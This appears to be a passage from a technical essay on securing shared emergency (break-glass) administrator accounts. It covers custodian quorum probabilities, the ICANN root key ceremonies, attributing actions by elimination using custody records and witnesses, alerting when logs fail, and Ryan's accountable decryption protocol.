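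OpenBao, an open-source fork of Vault, made a similar change. OpenBao's *Deprecating Unauthenticated Generate Root Endpoints* announced that version 2.5.3 would disable the unauthenticated route by default and pointed users to a command that lets anyone with a sufficiently privileged token create root tokens alone, without a quorum. From version 2.6.0, according to OpenBao's *operator generate-root*, the quorum procedure runs through a route that requires sign-in.

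### Choosing k and n

In a k-of-n arrangement, n people are custodians and any k of them together can release the credential. Raising k makes it harder for custodians to conspire, but also harder to find enough of them at night.

Suppose any two of three custodians can open the account, and each is reachable with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All three are reachable with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, where the 3 counts the ways one custodian can be missing. The chance of reaching at least two is therefore 0.896. If each custodian is corrupt with probability 0.01, also independently, the same calculation gives the chance that enough are corrupt to open the account by themselves.

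| Rule | Enough custodians reachable | Enough custodians corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 64% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 0.003% |

Requiring two people out of two protects against a single thief but is a bad plan for an emergency, since it fails more than a third of the time. Going from 2 of 3 to 3 of 5 reduces both failed releases and the chance of a corrupt quorum. Going from 3 of 5 to 2 of 5 cuts failed releases from 5.8% to 0.7% but makes a corrupt quorum about a hundred times more likely. An organisation can avoid that trade-off by adding people, because 3 of 7 is better than 2 of 5 on both measures, but it must train, vet, telephone and eventually replace every extra custodian.

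When two people know each combination to a two-lock safe, opening it takes one person from each pair, so two people who know the same combination can't get in. If each person can be reached 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of opening the safe is 92.2%, against 97.3% if any two of the four could open it.

Both probabilities are assumptions. Whether a custodian is "reachable" depends on how long the organisation can wait, and it could estimate that probability by ringing custodians unannounced a few times a year. It has no comparable way to measure corruption, and 1% is only a convenient number for comparing rules. The comparison also assumes that the list of custodians is up to date. If one of three custodians resigns and nobody reissues the shares, 2 of 3 becomes 2 of 2, and the chance of success falls from 89.6% to 64%. The right response to a resignation is to issue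 a fresh set of shares to different holders, which Vault lets a quorum do.

### When custodians fail together

All of these figures assume that one custodian's absence or dishonesty has no bearing on another's, and in a real organisation it usually does.

Suppose that a storm, phone network failure or similar event makes every custodian unreachable one night in twenty, and that the earlier figures hold on other nights. The chance of assembling 2 of 5 custodians falls from 99.3% to 94.4%. Adding custodians barely helps, because even with a hundred the chance could not exceed 95%. These figures are still optimistic because they treat such events as unrelated to the emergency. If the emergency is itself a mobile network failure, and the organisation reaches its custodians on their mobiles, the chance of assembling a quorum is close to zero, however high the average is.

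The haulage firm might appoint three custodians in Leeds and two in Rotterdam and require three of the five. If a flood cuts off Leeds, the two in Rotterdam can't form a quorum. The firm does better with a separate emergency account in each city, each with its own key and 2-of-3 custodians. The probability that at least one city can open its account is then 98.9%, or 89.6% if Leeds is cut off. A thief now has two groups to corrupt, so the chance of a corrupt quorum in at least one city doubles to about 0.06%. That increase seems acceptable in return for keeping access after the loss of a city.

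A shared manager also makes a corrupt quorum more likely. If three of the five custodians report to one person who can get them to do as he asks, that manager effectively controls a quorum. Assuming, as before, that each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a corrupt quorum rises from 0.001% to at least 1%, a thousandfold increase, even though the rule is still "3 of 5".

Shared equipment can undermine a multi-person approval rule even when every approver is honest. Barrett and colleagues point out that approvers in a large organisation often all use the same centrally managed workstations, and that an attacker who can compromise one workstation can probably compromise several. For very risky operations, Google therefore requires a further approval from a different kind of device, a hardened phone. An emergency account may have to work without that phone approval, but the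 same principle applies, so custodians who enter shares in Vault should not all use laptops that one team administers with one tool.

### The internet's root key

A well-documented quorum protects the root key for DNS, the system computers use to look up internet names. DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers check that DNS answers are genuine, and the signatures lead back to this single key. IANA, the part of the internet coordinating body ICANN that looks after the key, uses it in a ceremony every three months.

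The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020) describes how ICANN controls access to the internet's root key. ICANN flies in trusted representatives from a pool of 14 people around the world. At a secure site in California or Virginia, they pass fingerprint and retina scanners and use physical keys to open deposit boxes containing electronic cards. The cards activate a hardware security module, which stores the root key and signs with it. Staff record every step, and nobody leaves until the work is finished.

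On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff at the Californian site discovered a fault in one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) described a malfunction in one of the mechanisms protecting the safes and stated that the contents were not at risk. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the fault had cut off access to one safe and that the ceremony might move to a complete replica of the facility in Virginia. IANA repaired the safe instead. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock, while staff guarded the room in shifts and the participants stayed in hotels for three extra nights. According to Davies's *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020), repairs began on a Friday and IANA aimed to hold the ceremony on Saturday at 18:00 UTC. The repairs overran, and that evening Davies (2020) announced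 that the safe was open and set the start for midnight UTC, about three days late.

Every custodian had turned up, but the lock failed. The k of n calculation covers only the people. If the safe has a 1% chance of jamming, a 99.3% chance of assembling a quorum becomes about a 98.3% chance of reaching the credentials. IANA could tolerate the delay because ICANN usually prepares the keys a quarter in advance, according to Domain Incite, a trade news site. An organisation locked out of its own systems has no such reserve, so its second safe has to be close enough to use the same night, and staff need to know in advance how long to spend on a stuck lock before going there.

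Two months later, the custodians could not travel because of the pandemic. They lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States. No one had planned for a single event that would stop them all, and their geographical spread, which protects against a fire or a flood, made the problem worse. Domain Incite reported that without a ceremony, DNSSEC checks would begin failing in July.

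IANA considered drilling the deposit boxes, but staff were reluctant to drill again after February. With the ICANN board's approval, it had four representatives wrap their physical keys in opaque material and post them in tamper-evident bags. ICANN staff in California would stand in for the representatives and open the bags only during the ceremony, so that each representative could check on a live stream that the key was as they had sent it. Afterwards, four different employees would each arrange for a courier to return one key. The ceremony would cover nine months instead of three, to avoid repeating this process soon.

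The plan was sensible, but it weakened the arrangement. The representatives are there partly because most of them don't work for ICANN, and for one ceremony ICANN employees held all the keys. The owners could see misuse and object, but they could no longer prevent it by withholding their keys. Other organisations should decide beforehand whether custodians may pass on their keys or shares in a crisis, and who has to agree, because otherwise somebody will improvise a procedure during an outage.

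### Being able to refuse

A quorum is useful only if its members sometimes refuse a request. Barrett and colleagues observe that an engineer may not feel comfortable turning down a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. They advise anyone building a joint approval system to make sure first that "the technology and social dynamics allow someone to say no", and consider the system of little value otherwise. Their advice comes from experience, without figures on how often approvers give in, but it fits the problem of custodians who share a manager. If two custodians in a 3 of 5 scheme can't refuse, a requester needs only one of the other three to agree.

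The custodian of an emergency account probably faces more pressure to approve a request than someone handling everyday approvals. Customers are complaining, the person asking is often the most senior engineer available, and a refusal might prolong the outage. Releasing the credential also means approving everything the account can do, and Barrett and colleagues note that an approver can be much more confident when approving one specific action.

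Organisations can make it easier for custodians to refuse a request. They can choose custodians from outside the requester's reporting line, perhaps from finance or legal, whose promotions don't depend on the operations director. They can also give custodians a short list of questions to ask every time, including which incident this is, what happened when the engineer tried the normal route, and who else knows. The questions then look like procedure rather than suspicion of a colleague. Custodians should ring back on a number from the printed list, since a caller can impersonate the chief executive. If a custodian feels unable to refuse, Barrett and colleagues suggest letting her escalate the approval to a security or investigations team afterwards. That is too late to stop a theft of data, but it gives requesters who know about it a reason not to misuse the process.

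Drills can also test whether custodians refuse improper requests. Microsoft's drills check that authorised staff can get in, and an organisation could occasionally add a request that ought to fail, such as a plausible engineer asking for the key late on a Friday without an incident number. If every custodian hands it over, the quorum has failed to protect the key, and the organisation can find out why before a thief tries the same thing.

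## Knowing which person used a shared account

Custodians control whether a credential leaves the safe, but they have little control over what someone does after signing in with it. From then on, the organisation relies on being able to find out who did what, which takes more than the log alone when the account is shared.

### What accountability requires

Accountability for an action requires a record of the action, evidence that ties it to one person, and an obligation for that person to answer for it to somebody who can act on the answer. An organisation can lose any one of these and keep the other two.

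An old network switch may not log the commands it receives. If an engineer takes its password out of the safe, the company knows who had access and can question her, but it can't check her answers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, warns that using a break-glass account may generate no event logs. A company whose six administrators share one root password has a complete list of changes but can't tell from it who made each one. A contractor may sign in under his own name and have every command logged, but leave before anyone reads the log, under a contract that gives the company no recourse against him.

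A unique user identity only ties an action to a person, so GCSB's *Identification, Authentication and Authorisation* (2025) claims too much when it says that unique identities ensure accountability. Sharing an account breaks that tie but doesn't affect the other two parts of accountability, the log and the duty to answer for what was done. The log is as complete as it would be for a personal account, provided the account's users can't alter it, and the duty to answer depends on who reviews the use afterwards.

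### The argument against sharing

Tenable's *1.7 WN16-00-000080*, a copy of a US military configuration rule for Windows servers, makes the strong claim that a shared account leaves no way to provide individual accountability. The argument behind it is short:

1. The log names only the account.
2. Several people can use the account.
3. Therefore nobody can tie an action in the log to one person.

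A sign-in log usually identifies only the account, but it also records the time, the network address and sometimes the machine or security key. The argument that nobody can tell who used a shared account therefore also assumes that neither these details nor any evidence outside the log can narrow down the list of people.

Sharing an account makes it unclear who took an action only if more than one person could have used the account at that moment. Six administrators may be able to use it over a year, but perhaps only one could at 02:58 on a particular night. If a custody record shows that one administrator held the only credential from 02:20 to 03:25, nobody else could have signed in during that time, so sharing the account doesn't obscure who used it then.

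Identifying who used a shared account by elimination is only as reliable as the evidence that rules out everyone else. The credential has to be one that nobody can copy, such as a hardware key. With a password, anyone who has seen it since it was last changed could have used the account. The Australian Signals Directorate wants each break-glass account to have a custodian who is the only person who knows its credentials, and who changes them after anyone else has had access. Until the custodian changes the password, two people know it, and either could be responsible for what the account does.

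There must also be no other way into the account. Any spare key must still be in its bag, and nobody can have secretly registered another. An investigator can check for newly registered keys in Entra, which writes an audit entry whenever someone registers one, according to *Auditing FIDO2 authentication for Windows Sign-in* (LijuV, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft cloud architect. FIDO2 is the technical standard behind these hardware keys.

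The person who signed in may not be the person who acted. Someone else could have used an earlier session left open on another machine, or a thief could have copied a live one. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Session Reuse with Suspicious Graph Access* is a rule that detects when a user signs in and the same session then appears at a different network address, which may mean that someone has stolen it.

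An organization can share an account and still know who used it, but only if it keeps extra records, some of which people have to write by hand in the middle of the night. An organization that doesn't keep those records can't answer the argument against sharing accounts.

### What the official rules ask for

Microsoft advises against associating an emergency account with any individual. It says that sharing these accounts lets an organisation manage them together with the emergency accounts that most organisations also need for other critical systems. It offers individual accounts as an alternative to provide accountability.

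A shared account still works when the person who normally looks after it has resigned or is asleep, while an individual account puts a name in the log. But with individual accounts, a firm with six administrators has to guard six accounts with permanent full rights and remove each one when its owner leaves. Owners who keep their keys at home can use them without a custodian's agreement. The log also shows only the account owner's name, even if the owner lent the key to a colleague, so the firm still needs some record of custody. Individual accounts probably suit administrators who are scattered across several countries and can't get to a safe. Administrators who work in one or two buildings can keep a quorum and get the names another way.

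New Zealand's manual has no option for individual emergency accounts. GCSB bans shared credentials for administrator accounts, a rule it added between the September 2024 and April 2025 editions, according to *NZISM 3.8 to 3.9*, a public comparison of the two. Break-glass accounts are exempt from that ban, but GCSB also requires any agency that allows shared accounts to have an independent, logged means of identifying the user. Its examples are guest and temporary staff accounts, but the wording covers every shared account. An agency should therefore still be able to tell who used an emergency account, even though it is instructed not to associate the account with an individual. That instruction makes sense as a rule about ownership, so that the agency doesn't lose the account when one person resigns.

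New Zealand's break-glass exemption may not cover Confidential, Secret and Top Secret systems. GCSB attaches the exemption only to the ban on sharing administrator credentials, but a separate control for these systems bans shared credentials for all accounts. An agency with such a system should ask GCSB before relying on the exemption.

The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that work done with a break-glass account "will not be directly attributable to individuals", so it tells organisations to document who used the account, why, and what they did. Its general rule on shared accounts, revised in September 2026, still requires their users to be uniquely identifiable. The two positions are consistent if the identification can be indirect.

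### PCI DSS requirement 8.2.2

PCI DSS is the security standard for businesses that handle payment card data. WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials* reproduces the relevant requirement from version 4.0.1. It permits shared accounts only as an exception and on six conditions:

- Staff can't use the account unless an exceptional circumstance requires it.
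- They use it only for as long as that circumstance lasts.
- Someone documents the business justification.
- Management explicitly approves the use.
- Someone confirms the user's identity before granting access.
- Every action is attributable to an individual user.

The explanatory text's example of an exceptional circumstance is "break the glass" administrator access, used when all other authentication methods have failed. All six conditions still apply during an outage, so a company has to decide in advance which manager can approve use of the account at three in the morning.

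The same text says that sharing credentials makes it "impossible" to trace activity to an individual, but it also requires organisations to do so. These statements conflict only if the log is the sole evidence. A custodian who recognises the engineer at the safe door has confirmed her identity. Attributing every action to her is harder, because the organisation needs to know who was at the keyboard throughout the session.

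The PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?* recommends a password vault, which checks who is asking before it releases a shared password and keeps a record. If the identity provider fails, this works only if the vault doesn't rely on it. A vault can avoid adding to the number of people who know the password by signing the user in without displaying it. The standard also suggests sudo, a command that lets a named user run particular commands with administrator rights, but it doesn't help when the user can't sign in to their named account.

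Assessors test the requirement by examining account lists and documentation, reading policies and interviewing administrators. None of the test procedures includes picking a past emergency and identifying who did what. A company could pass with a well-written policy and still be unable to do this, so it should try it after a drill.

### A separate key for each custodian

An organisation can keep one shared account and register a different hardware key for each custodian. The sign-in may then show which custodian's key was used.

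AWS's *You can now assign multiple MFA devices in IAM* explains that a customer can register up to eight devices for a root user or other AWS user, any one of which is enough to sign in. CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records which device the person used at sign-in. In AWS's sample records, a root sign-in has a time, a network address and a device identifier, but the records of later actions have no device identifier. One sample record of a root user changing the account's security devices contains the account, a temporary access key, the network address and the time the session began, 46 minutes earlier. To identify the person, an investigator has to trace the action back to the start of the session, then to the sign-in and the device, and finally to the device's holder, which requires a list of who holds which device.

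It is less clear whether Entra records which hardware key someone used. Microsoft's *signIn resource type* describes fields for the authentication methods a person used, but a record that someone used a hardware key doesn't necessarily show which one. In a 2024 forum post, *FIDO2 Key Audit Logs*, the administrator Brok3NSpear complained that the basic view of a sign-in didn't even show that someone had used a hardware key, though this is a single report and may be out of date. Microsoft has since added a last-used date for each registered method to a test version of its programming interface, according to michev.info's *Last used data for authentication methods is now available on the Graph*, but that date can identify only the latest use.

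The workstation has better evidence. LijuV explains that ordinary Windows logon events do not show whether someone used a hardware key, but a separate Windows log, WebAuthN, records the identifier of the key that completed a sign-in, which matches the one Entra stored when the key was registered. The log also records every attempt at the key's PIN, including wrong ones, so someone who borrowed the key and had to guess the PIN would leave traces. LijuV was describing sign-in to Windows itself, so a drill should confirm that the same entries appear when an administrator signs in to Entra through a browser.

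If each custodian has their own key, the log identifies the custodian, who may not be the person using the account. For example, if the organisation has followed the advice to choose custodians who are not administrators, the log might show the finance director's key when an engineer did the work. The key then shows who released the access, but the organisation needs another record to identify the engineer.

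### Named workstations and witnesses

Requiring people to use one designated workstation narrows down where they were. Entra records the name and identifier of devices registered with it, according to Microsoft's *deviceDetail resource type*. The haulage firm gave its workstation a local account so that people could still log in during a directory failure. A drill should check that the machine's name still appears in the sign-in log when someone uses that account. The network address is a poor substitute because it changes if the firm switches to its mobile router.

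Microsoft puts a session identifier into the tokens it issues so that later actions can be connected to the sign-in. The same identifier appears in the sign-in log and in the logs for email, file storage, Teams and Microsoft Graph, the interface through which many tools change accounts. Some summarised email entries lack it. Investigators can use the identifier to group actions and the workstation name to find the room they came from, but if two people were in that room, either could have been using the keyboard.

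A witness can establish who used the account by watching the session and writing down who is typing and when that changes. The witness has to stay until the end but doesn't have to understand the commands, which the log records, so a custodian from finance can do it.

Google mostly uses software to require a second person. Even emergency access to its most sensitive services needs a colleague's approval (Google, 2024), and a safe proxy, a tool that runs commands on an engineer's behalf, holds risky ones until a colleague approves them. The exception is a lockout, when one engineer may open a command-line session alone. Google keeps the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of the session. The transcript records only the commands, so whoever controls the hardware has to identify the engineer. A smaller firm that keeps its workstation in a locked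 room can be stricter and refuse to open the room for one person.

### The custody record

A custody record can be very simple. In Western Australia's schools, where a training room may have a single shared login, the WA Department of Education's *Identity and Access Management* has the trainer write down which user is on which device. For an emergency account, each entry needs:

- the account, the credential and the serial number of its bag
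- the incident and the reason normal access would not do
- the names of the custodians who released the credential and the person who took it
- the times it left and came back
- the serial number of the new bag, and the state of any spare credential

A custodian should write each log entry, since a borrower who intends to misuse the account will not record its use honestly. A paper log kept in another room is harder to tamper with, because a person signed in as a full administrator can alter many electronic records.

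The times matter most. CloudTrail's sample records use UTC, the international reference time, while a custodian usually writes down the time on her watch. In summer, that puts an entry made in Leeds an hour ahead of the log and one made in Rotterdam two hours ahead. Each entry should therefore state its time zone. Noting the sign-in time also helps, because the logs record it too, and any difference that remains once the time zones are matched shows how far off the watch is.

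### Reconstructing one night

The haulage firm's directory server in Leeds fails one night in July. Two administrators, Dacre and Moss, come in. Pell from finance and Whitlock from legal, both custodians, release the key to the Leeds emergency account, and Pell stays in the workstation room to take notes. A spare key for the account is in another safe.

A week later someone notices an administrator account called svc-backup2, and nobody admits to creating it. The firm has a custody record, the workstation's log, Microsoft's cloud logs and Pell's notes. The cloud logs are in UTC, so the firm adds an hour.

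| Time in Leeds | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:20 | Custody record | Pell and Whitlock open the bag and give the key to Dacre |
| 02:31 | Workstation log | The Leeds key completes a sign-in with the correct PIN |
| 02:31 | Cloud logs | The emergency account signs in from the workstation and a session begins |
| 02:31 | Pell's notes | Dacre touches the key; Moss is also in the room |
| 02:44 | Cloud logs | The session creates temporary accounts for two dispatchers |
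| 02:50 | Pell's notes | Dacre goes out to ring the server's supplier; Moss takes the keyboard |
| 02:58 | Cloud logs | The session creates svc-backup2 |
| 03:05 | Pell's notes | Dacre returns and takes over |
| 03:12 | Pell's notes | Dacre signs out |
| 03:25 | Custody record | Dacre returns the key; Pell and Whitlock seal it in a new bag |
| 09:10 | Custody record | The spare key's bag is unopened and its serial number is correct |

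The investigator starts with the creation of svc-backup2 at 02:58 and uses the session identifier to trace it to the sign-in at 02:31. Every request in the session came from the workstation's network address, so there is no sign that anyone stole it. The workstation log shows that the Leeds key opened the session. According to the custody record, Dacre had that key, but Pell's notes show that Moss was at the keyboard from 02:50 to 03:05, so Moss created the account.

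The answer depends on how accurate Pell's watch was. If it was more than seven minutes fast, Dacre was already back by 02:58, and if it was more than eight minutes slow, he hadn't left yet. But Pell also noted the sign-in at 02:31, which matches both logs to within about a minute.

The other three records are accurate, but without Pell's notes they all point to Dacre. He took the key, it opened the session, the session created svc-backup2, and he returned the key. None of the three shows that Moss was in the room. Dacre could say that he was on the phone at 02:58, and the supplier might confirm it, but that would show only that somebody else may have been typing. The firm could have avoided the problem by making Dacre sign out before he left and Moss sign in again with the key, with a new entry in the custody record. Moss's actions would then have been logged in a separate session.

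The other records protect against different gaps.

| Missing record | What the firm can still show | What it can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Pell's notes | Dacre held the key that opened the session | Who was typing at 02:58 |
| Custody record | Moss was typing in a session opened with the Leeds key | Who agreed to release the key, and who had it after 03:12 |
| Workstation log | Moss was typing, and nobody had opened the spare key's bag | Which key opened the session, except by ruling out the spare |
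| Cloud logs | Moss was at the keyboard from 02:50 to 03:05 | That the session created svc-backup2 at all |

The workstation log is the easiest to do without, because the unopened bag holding the spare key leads to the same answer. The firm has no substitute for the cloud logs, because Pell could write down who was typing but not what every command did.

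## Alerts and records that survive the outage

The haulage firm found svc-backup2 a week late because nobody had set an alert for the emergency account creating another administrator. The investigation relied on cloud logs that had kept running while the directory server was down. A different outage might stop those logs too, so an organisation has to plan how it will learn of each use of the account and where it will keep the records.

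### What should raise an alarm

People sign in to ordinary accounts all day, so a monitoring team has to guess which sign-ins are suspicious. An emergency account is easier to monitor because it should normally be unused. Four events should trigger an alarm, and no single system can detect them all.

| Event | How the firm learns of it | When to raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the seal | A custodian rings the duty officer; a sensor on the safe door | Before the key changes hands |
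| The account signs in | Sign-in log | On every attempt, including failures |
| The account does something sensitive | Audit log of the service concerned | At each action |
| Nobody returns the key | A timer that the duty officer starts at release | When the agreed time runs out |

The call about the seal gives the earliest warning and doesn't depend on any log. Sensitive actions include creating an administrator, registering another key, relaxing a sign-in policy and exporting data in bulk. Changing log or alert settings is also sensitive, because the person may be preparing to hide what they do next. Barrett and colleagues also describe tripwires, which are extra audit events that a central team adds without telling many people.

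The duty officer learns more by comparing the sign-in and safe alarms. A sign-in when nobody has opened a safe is the most serious alarm, because it means someone has a key or session that the firm doesn't know about. If someone opens a safe and no sign-in follows within half an hour, the officer should ring and ask why.

The alarm has to reach somebody other than the person using the account. Microsoft has notifications go to other administrators and suggests naming them "Notify Global Administrator", but in a firm with six administrators that list probably includes the person using the account. The recipient also needs a way to intervene. If no ordinary administrator can sign in, the Rotterdam emergency account may be the only one able to disable the Leeds account, so an alarm about one city's account should also go to the other city's custodians.

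### Microsoft's sample rule

Microsoft publishes a ready-made alert for emergency account sign-ins. The organisation first sets Entra to send its sign-in log to Azure Monitor, Microsoft's monitoring service. An administrator then copies the account's object ID, which stays the same if somebody renames the account, into a query that searches the log for it. Any match triggers the alert, which has severity 0, the highest, and notifies people by email, text message, push notification or voice call.

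A threshold of zero is right for an account that nobody should be using. The query doesn't filter by result, so failed attempts also trigger the alert.

The rule covers only sign-ins, so the firm needs separate rules for what the account does afterwards. Someone has to add each new emergency account to the query by hand. The organisation also chooses how often the query runs, and a long interval delays the alarm. On the night in July, a query that ran every hour on the hour would have raised the alarm at 03:00, 29 minutes after the sign-in and two minutes after svc-backup2 appeared.

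The notification may fail in the same emergency that requires the account. A mobile network outage, for example, would also stop text messages and voice calls to mobiles. Staff couldn't read an emailed alert during an Entra outage if they need Entra to open their mailboxes. The alert rule also depends on the sign-in log reaching Azure Monitor.

### Alerts that failed silently

That last dependency has failed before. On 2 September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents began stopping some of them from uploading logs. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* lists Entra's sign-in logs and the routing of logs into Azure Monitor among the services affected, and the sample rule depends on both. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to find a partial workaround, and some of the records were permanently lost.

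A code fault kept a subset of Entra sign-ins from reaching Defender for Cloud Apps, another Microsoft security product, between 17 February and 17 November 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). The records stayed in Entra, so an alert rule that read them from there would have worked. Customers who relied on Defender for alerts may have received none for the missing sign-ins, and Microsoft didn't tell them about the fault until 16 March 2026.

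Drills would probably not have revealed the missing sign-in records. An organisation that tested its account every 90 days would have held three drills in the period. Microsoft hasn't published what share of sign-ins went missing, but if one in ten did, at random, the chance that at least one of the three drills would have gone unrecorded is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

Cloud monitoring can also fail together with the systems it monitors. Microsoft's *Azure status history* lists Azure Monitor among the services disrupted by a power failure in the West US region on 7 February 2026, and mentions delayed telemetry. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on its 12 June 2025 outage. Google's engineers were working on the fault within two minutes, but the first public notice took about an hour because the status page was also down. Some customers ran their monitoring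 on Google Cloud and received no signal. Google promised to keep its monitoring and communication running through future outages.

An organisation can set up an alarm that goes off when sign-in records stop arriving. A small program signs in to a harmless test account every ten minutes, and a monitor at a different provider checks that the record of each sign-in arrives through the same pipeline as the real ones. If a record is missing, the monitor phones the duty officer. If the pipeline were losing one record in ten at random, this would detect the fault within four hours about 92% of the time. A test account that signs in with a password may not reveal a fault that affects only hardware keys, so the drills are still necessary.

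### Records the account cannot change

Someone using an emergency account can usually erase the evidence that they used it. In Entra, a Global Administrator can take control of the firm's Azure subscriptions, and one of those normally holds the alert rule and the log store. The firm therefore needs a copy of its logs where the account has no rights, such as in a separate cloud organisation with its own administrators, whose credentials are kept in a different safe.

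Write-once storage protects records from those administrators too, because nobody can alter or delete a record until a set date. Some products offer a weaker mode in which a privileged user can lift the lock, which organisations should avoid for this purpose. Write-once storage protects only records that have already arrived. Someone with the emergency account could still switch off forwarding, so the receiving system needs to raise a separate alarm when records stop arriving.

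Records should be kept for a long time. When Microsoft disclosed the Defender fault in March 2026, customers could fill the nine-month gap from Entra's records if they still had them. An organisation that kept those records for 180 days had none from before 17 September 2025, so it could check only the last two months of the gap.

If the network is down, a machine can store its log entries locally and forward them later. This worked only partly in 2024, when Microsoft's faulty agents kept writing to a local cache but new entries overwrote the oldest once it filled up, according to the security news site CISO2CISO. If a cache holds seven days of records and forwarding stops for seventeen, the first ten days are lost, and an intruder's original sign-in may be among them. The emergency workstation should have room for the longest outage the firm can imagine, which costs little for one machine.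 The person using it shouldn't be an administrator of the workstation, or they could delete the entries before it forwards them.

The custody record and the witness's notes are on paper, so they need neither power nor a network and survive almost anything except a fire. The custodian who writes the entry can also ring the duty officer, which gives the firm a second alert route. She should have a landline number as well as a mobile one, and a way to reach somebody outside the building. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that the company's staff handbook was down during the Google outage, but that employees coordinated through a separate incident platform and Slack.

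### What an open session hides

Even a log that survives intact can be of little use if it records that an interactive session began but not what someone did in it. Insiders can also get round many session recorders, and Barrett and colleagues add that even a complete recording can be hard to read. Someone has to replay full-screen programs to understand them, and one connection can mix the contents of several sessions.

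An interface that allows many actions is hard to audit. The remedy is to give people narrow commands that each do one thing and log it. Barrett and colleagues compare several ways to send a new configuration file to a web server. They rate an ordinary remote login as poor for auditing because it also permits everything else. They give a good rating to a login that can run only one short script, which receives the file, checks it and restarts the server. A copy of the file, or its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file), then captures reasonably well what happened in the session. An attacker could still send a harmful configuration, but investigators would know exactly what the attacker had sent.

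The haulage firm could write a command that creates a temporary dispatcher account, asks for an incident number and removes the account after a day. Google requires a similar reference, such as a ticket or case number, so that a program can check the log against it. With this command, Moss would have had less reason to be in the administrator console at 02:58.

Emergencies are often situations for which nobody has written a command. Barrett and colleagues therefore allow an interactive session when the narrow commands aren't enough. A firm can write commands for the outages it expects, such as a failed directory server or a bad sign-in policy, and keep the full session for the rest, with a witness present. The problem is worst on servers and network equipment, whereas Entra normally records each administrative change separately, whichever tool the administrator used.

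### When the logging is down too

Suppose the July outage had also cut off the firm's log store and stopped Azure Monitor. The firm would have to decide whether the emergency account should work when nobody can log its use. If the account works only when logging does, it is useless in a serious outage. Dispatchers need to work, so the firm should let Dacre in and collect other evidence of the account's use. An organisation guarding something a thief needs to read only once, such as model weights, might reasonably block the account instead.

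The duty officer first notes when logging stopped and how she confirmed it. If it stopped ten minutes before someone asked for the key, the failure might be part of an attack. Before Dacre changes anything, he exports a list of all administrators, their registered keys and the sign-in policies, and Pell keeps the copy. Pell writes down who is typing, and a camera with no network connection films the screen. At the end, Dacre exports the list again. Nobody wipes or reuses the workstation until the firm has copied its log.

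| Evidence that remains | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Custody record | Who released the key, to whom and when | Everything done with it |
| Pell's notes and the film | Who was typing, and what appeared on the screen | What a script did in the background |
| Workstation log | Which key signed in, and when | Changes inside the cloud service |
| Entra's own records, once reachable | The sign-in and each change, if Entra went on recording | Anything Entra failed to write |
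| Lists from before and after | Every lasting difference in what was listed | Changes that someone reversed, and anything they only read |

Comparing the two lists would have revealed svc-backup2 the same night. The comparison is a partial substitute for the cloud logs and would catch most clumsy misuse, but it can't detect copying. Someone who reads the payroll database or a folder of passwords leaves no difference between the lists, so if no log recorded the reading, the only evidence is whatever the witness saw or the camera recorded.

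### Making evidence a condition of opening

Cryptographers have tried to close this gap by designing systems in which no one can read data without leaving evidence. *Auditing without Leaks Despite Curiosity* (2025), a theoretical paper on shared storage, requires that once a read has gone far enough to take effect, every complete audit from then on identifies the reader.

In *Making Decryption Accountable*, Ryan (2017) describes the sealed envelope he left his parents when he went out as a teenager, with his plans inside. They could open it if he didn't come home, and when he did, he could see that it was still sealed. Encryption alone doesn't allow this check, because nobody can tell whether someone who has an encrypted file and its key has decrypted it. Ryan therefore puts the key in a hardware device that never releases it and decrypts only after the request has been logged.

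The log is a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to a single hash, called the root. With four entries, the log hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair hashes together to get the root. To prove that the third entry is there, the log's operator supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first pair, and anyone can recompute the root. If the log grows to eight entries, the new root is the hash of the old root and one other value, so the operator can supply that value to prove that it has only added entries. Even in a log of 300,000 entries, proving that one is present takes at most nineteen hashes.

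To decrypt a file, the person with the device (Ryan calls them the decrypting agent) goes through these steps:

1. Ask the device for the last root it saw, H.
2. Enter the decryption request in the log, which now has a new root, H′.
3. Get one proof that the request is in the log with root H′, and another that this log only adds to the log with root H.
4. Give the device the request, H′ and both proofs.
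5. The device checks the proofs, decrypts the file and replaces H with H′.

The person who encrypted the file can watch the log for its hash. Ryan also describes a more private version, in which people can count the decryptions but can't tell which files were decrypted.

Ryan points out that the log's operator could keep two logs, one for the device and a clean one for the public, and each would pass every check. To prevent this, the device also signs its current root together with a value that nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. The public can then check that the device's root fits the log they can see. Without the unpredictable value, the agent could collect signatures in advance, decrypt a file and later present an old signature as new.

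Ryan describes the protocol informally and gives no formal proof of security. He argues that users can detect any decryption, provided the device is sound and they can reach both the log and the device. Anyone who is refused access should assume the agreement has broken down. He leaves other controls to govern who may request a decryption and what happens to the decrypted text, which its reader can copy freely. Users also have to trust the device's maker, and he suggests that an international coalition of companies with reputations to protect could build it jointly.

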